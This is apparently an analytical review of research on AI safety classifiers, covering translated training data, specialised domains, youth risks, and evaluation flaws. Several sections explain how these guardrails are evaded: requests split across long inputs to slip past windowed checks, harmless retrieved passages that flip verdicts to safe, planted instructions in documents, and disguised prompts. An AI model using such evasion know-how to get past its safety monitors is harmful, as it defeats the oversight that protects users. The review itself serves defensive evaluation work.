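*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its classifier, when first tested on translated prompts, missed far more harmful ones than it did in English. To fix this, the developers translated the harmful training examples. The classifier then labelled innocent sentences, such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", as harmful with near certainty. Every translated text in its training data was harmful, so the script alone predicted the label, much as the word "malware" can.

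The developers then translated both halves of each counterfactual pair into 46 languages. The translating model first labels the tone of the English prompt and then has to keep that tone, because models tend to turn slang and fragments into tidy, formal sentences. No translated example mixes languages, so the data only partly covers messages that do, such as those mixing Hindi with English.

A second model checks whether each translation of a harmful prompt still contains the same request. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied instead on their filters for refusals and repetition. Those filters can't detect a fluent translation that has turned a harmful request into a harmless one, and *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't estimate how often this happens.

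Adding languages also affected the classifier's performance on English. In one uncontrolled version, safe translations made up 65.6% of the data, and the classifier caught fewer harmful English prompts. The developers reduced that share to 44.7%, partly by limiting each language other than English to eight records per subcategory.

The published error rates, in per cent, vary widely between groups of languages:

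| Languages | Safe flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Safe flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |

For most languages other than English, the extra false positives reported in *HaloGuard 1.0* seem to come from the test and not from the language. The paper concludes that the smaller model's false positives are four to five times as common in most other languages as in English, but it uses an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from the seven English benchmarks. In the same table as the other languages, the English rate is 22.1%, about the same as the rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

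The classifier does have a serious problem with the Indic and Southeast Asian language groups. The developers attribute it to a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data for those groups, compared with 45.4% for English. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), and the classifier does much better on those languages. A shortage of harmful examples would also normally cause misses rather than false alarms.

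These two groups may also contain only one language each, Hindi for Indic and Thai for Southeast Asian. With that grouping, the table's averages match the published ones if each of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts counts once. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents the agreement between this table and its PolyGuardPrompts score as reassuring, but they are apparently the same evaluation. If so, 30 of the 46 languages have no published result, including Amharic and the other six African languages. The developers report that translating both halves reduced the script problem, but the remaining errors are concentrated in particular languages, and there may be more in untested languages.

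Translated prompts can also be culturally out of place, even if the grammar is perfect. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe how NVIDIA adapted the AEGIS2.0 data before translating it:

1. A language model picks out English texts that are tied to a particular culture.
2. Another model rewrites them for the target culture, still in English, by changing names, festivals, foods and places. An ethnic joke, for example, becomes one about a group that people there would recognise.
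3. Four models label the result, and the pipeline keeps it only if the majority agrees with the original label.
4. Google Translate translates the text.
5. The pipeline translates it back into English and discards it if a classifier labels this version differently from the original. Another model removes poor translations.

Steps 3 and 5 check safety only in English, so they avoid the problem that HaloGuard's checker had with Amharic. But step 5 also discards good translations when the translation back into English is wrong.

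The finished dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages. To measure the effect of cultural adaptation, Joshi and colleagues also trained a classifier on plain translations. Adaptation raised the average score over eight multilingual tests from 81.7% to 82.8%. The gain was 0.7 points for prompts and 0.1 for responses on the team's own test, which includes adapted texts, and 4.0 points on prompts from PolyGuardPrompts, which the team didn't adapt. Because the gain was small on the test where cultural fit should matter most, part of the improvement probably has another cause.

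Joshi and colleagues also found that training on four or more languages improved results in languages absent from training. Those unseen languages were mostly European, with a few others such as Korean and Hebrew, so the finding may not extend to languages like Amharic.

NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), the documentation page for the final classifier, lists a score of 85.3% on the team's own test and scores from 67.0% to 95.4% on four outside tests. The lowest is on XSafety, where PolyGuard also scores only 64.5%. Since the two classifiers were trained on very different data, XSafety may simply define harm differently.

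### Specialised subjects

In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may want to deceive investors, but a classifier trained only on the word's everyday meaning would probably not flag the question.

*ExpGuard* describes a classifier for finance, medicine and law. Its developers collected about 766,000 candidate terms from Wikipedia and reduced them to 2,646 with automatic filters, GPT-4o and three human reviewers. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts from each term's Wikipedia summary. It also turned Wikipedia articles into safe questions, and other models wrote compliant answers and refusals. Three models from different companies then labelled every text. The developers kept a text only if at least two of the models chose the same category and that category matched the text's intended purpose.

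The specialised texts make up 19,907 of the 56,653 training examples. The F1 scores below come from the team's own 2,275-example test. Aegis-Guard is an older NVIDIA classifier.

| Classifier | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| Aegis-Guard 7B, stricter version | 82.9% | 87.2% |
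| WildGuard 7B | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard 7B without specialised data | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| ExpGuard 7B | 93.3% | 92.7% |

On prompts, the specialised data accounts for nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard. On responses, it adds only 0.7 points, so most of the lead there comes from the rest of the training data or the underlying model. The specialised data also slightly improved the average score on public benchmarks, so it didn't reduce overall performance on ordinary subjects.

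However, the training and test prompts come from the same pipeline. GPT-4o wrote the harmful and safe prompts from different instructions, so the classifier could learn to tell them apart by style. Experts checked only the financial labels. They were co-authors with banking experience, and they revised labels that the models had already assigned, which tends to raise agreement.

Differences in policy also explain some of the gap. One prompt labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which means betting on every outcome at different bookmakers. The developers note in their explanation that this isn't always illegal, so a classifier that lets the prompt through may still interpret the term correctly. OpenAI's service probably also scores near zero because its policy doesn't cover most of these harms.

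### Young users

Policy matters even more in *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), because many of the risks it studies, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, aren't in general harm lists. The team collected 344 conversations from 15 volunteers aged 13 to 21 and split them into 3,999 short exchanges, of which 23% were risky. To cover rarer risks, they had GPT-4o invent scenarios with a young user and a chatbot persona, and DeepSeek R1 write the dialogues. Three models then checked the synthetic exchanges, leaving 8,450. The data covers 78 of the team's 91 listed risks. Some of the others can't occur in a dialogue, and the models refused to write about the rest.

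With their usual policies, general classifiers missed most of the risky exchanges in the test. OpenAI's moderation service caught 5%, Llama Guard 3 8%, WildGuard 35% and Aegis-Guard 45%. Adding the youth policy to Aegis-Guard's input raised its detection rate to 66%, but also raised its false positive rate from about 12% to 23% (calculated from the published precision and recall). Fine-tuning the same model on the youth data improved detection much more than adding the policy did. The resulting model, YouthSafe, caught 89% with a false positive rate of about 21%.

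Without the synthetic data, recall fell from 89% to 67%. But about 73% of the test exchanges are also synthetic, and Yu, Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for the real ones. The published counts are inconsistent, putting all 8,450 synthetic exchanges in the training set and 2,124 in the test set, so it isn't clear whether the sets overlap. The test also has a far higher share of risky exchanges than the volunteers' conversations. At the same error rates, precision would be about 56% on those conversations, compared with 88% on the test.

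### Harm spread over several turns

Yu, Liu and colleagues judged each exchange without the earlier conversation, and acknowledge that this can miss risks that develop over time. For example, a chatbot companion might tell a teenager that it is jealous of her friends, then that they don't really understand her. When she says she might skip a party, it replies, "Staying in with me sounds lovely." If the earlier conversation had been about her bad cold instead, the same exchange would be harmless. A classifier given only that exchange must label both conversations the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. More training data can't fix this unless the input also includes the earlier turns.

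The same limit applies to requests that an attacker splits into innocent-looking parts, and to long inputs that a classifier reads in pieces. HaloGuard's developers trained it on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens and suggest reading longer ones through overlapping windows. If windows of W tokens start every S tokens, any passage of up to W − S + 1 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. That is about 2,000 tokens at their example values of 4,096 and 2,048. A request whose parts are further apart can still go undetected. The 4,096-token windows are also more than three times as long as the longest training inputs.

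### Retrieved documents

Many applications look up documents related to a question and add them to the chat model's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (October 2025) measures how often a classifier's verdict changes when its input includes such documents. The researchers added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful prompts and tested three Llama Guard models and two general-purpose gpt-oss models.

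When the classifiers judged prompts, 10.9% of verdicts changed on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. It changed 24% of its verdicts, about nine in ten of them for the worse, and so caught roughly 19 fewer harmful prompts in every 100. When the classifiers judged chat models' answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed. People checked 150 of those changes and found 64% were for the worse.

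The length of the added text explains little of this, because adding a single passage had most of the effect. On safe prompts, about 14% of verdicts changed, and two-thirds of the changes were corrections. Harmless documents thus tend to push verdicts towards "safe", whatever the prompt. This is similar to raising the threshold, so a developer could compensate by using a lower threshold for inputs with documents, but only partly, because some verdicts changed in the opposite direction.

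The researchers tried two remedies. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered the rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 points for prompts and 1.5 for answers. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced changes in most cases, but for four of the five prompt classifiers, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse.

An application can avoid part of the problem by showing the classifier only the user's own words. It then has to check the documents separately, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. The study didn't train a classifier on prompts with documents. A developer could easily try this with synthetic data by attaching the same harmless passages to both halves of a counterfactual pair and keeping the labels. The test should then use a different kind of document, such as company emails, to check that the classifier hasn't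 only learned to ignore Wikipedia.

### Disguised requests

Attackers can disguise harmful prompts in new ways once a classifier recognises the old ones, so adding training data may only change which attacks it misses. ExpGuard added 270 disguised prompts about specialised subjects to its training data, and the retrained classifier detected more attacks than every other classifier tested. But the program that wrote those prompts was also one of the four attack methods in the test, so part of the gain may be limited to prompts from that program.

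*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, from November 2025, compares the accuracy of open classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell the most, by the 57.2 points noted earlier. However, about 500 of the public prompts are safe, while all but ten of the new ones are harmful, so a classifier that rarely flags anything scores much higher on the public set than on the new one. The last two columns below correct for this. They are estimates from the published totals and assume that each classifier labelled all ten safe new prompts correctly.

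| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard 3's gap shrinks from 26 points to about three, because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The gaps for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain very large, even with a margin of error of about eight points on the new set. The new prompts were written for the study around attack styles that were expected to work, so the results don't show how often these classifiers would miss a typical new attack.

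### What a fair held-out test requires

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, February 2026) reports a larger test that uses 18 public datasets rather than one person's new prompts. The datasets contain about 105,000 texts, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary messages. Fomin trained linear probes on the internal activations of chat models and tested them in two ways. In the usual way, each dataset supplies both training and test examples. In the stricter way, called leave-one-dataset-out, the probe is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one, in turn for each dataset.

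For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored a random malicious text above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time in the usual test and 91.2% of the time in the stricter one. Across four chat models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Much of the difference comes from recognising the dataset. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless texts, so a probe that can tell where a text comes from also knows its label. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. To find the features behind this shortcut, he compared each feature's weight in the full probe, w, with its weight w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after retraining without dataset i:

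r = minᵢ (w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w)

A feature with r near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed. If removing one collection of emails cuts the weight from 0.8 to 0.1, r is at most 0.125, and the feature probably reflects something about that collection. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Balancing the classes, reweighting examples and training the probe to ignore the source all failed to close the gap.

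Removing a dataset for the stricter test may also remove the only examples of one type of attack, and the datasets may define harm differently, so the gap combines several kinds of shift. Fomin's probes are also simpler than most safety classifiers. But the same check would suit synthetic data, where a generator or a set of instructions can leave patterns as distinctive as a dataset's. HaloGuard's split by concept can't remove these patterns, because one pipeline generates both the training and the test data. To test for them, a developer could leave out everything from one generator, or every translation into one language.

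The test should include texts from real users like those the product serves, labeled by people who know both the subject and the policy. Each group needs enough safe and harmful texts for its results to be reported separately, because an average over 17 languages can hide a 68.5% false positive rate in one of them. With 200 safe prompts in a language, a false positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Covering HaloGuard's 46 languages this way would take 9,200 safe prompts and a similar number of harmful ones. That is far fewer than its 1.2 million training records, but people who read Amharic, Yoruba and the other languages would have to collect and label them.
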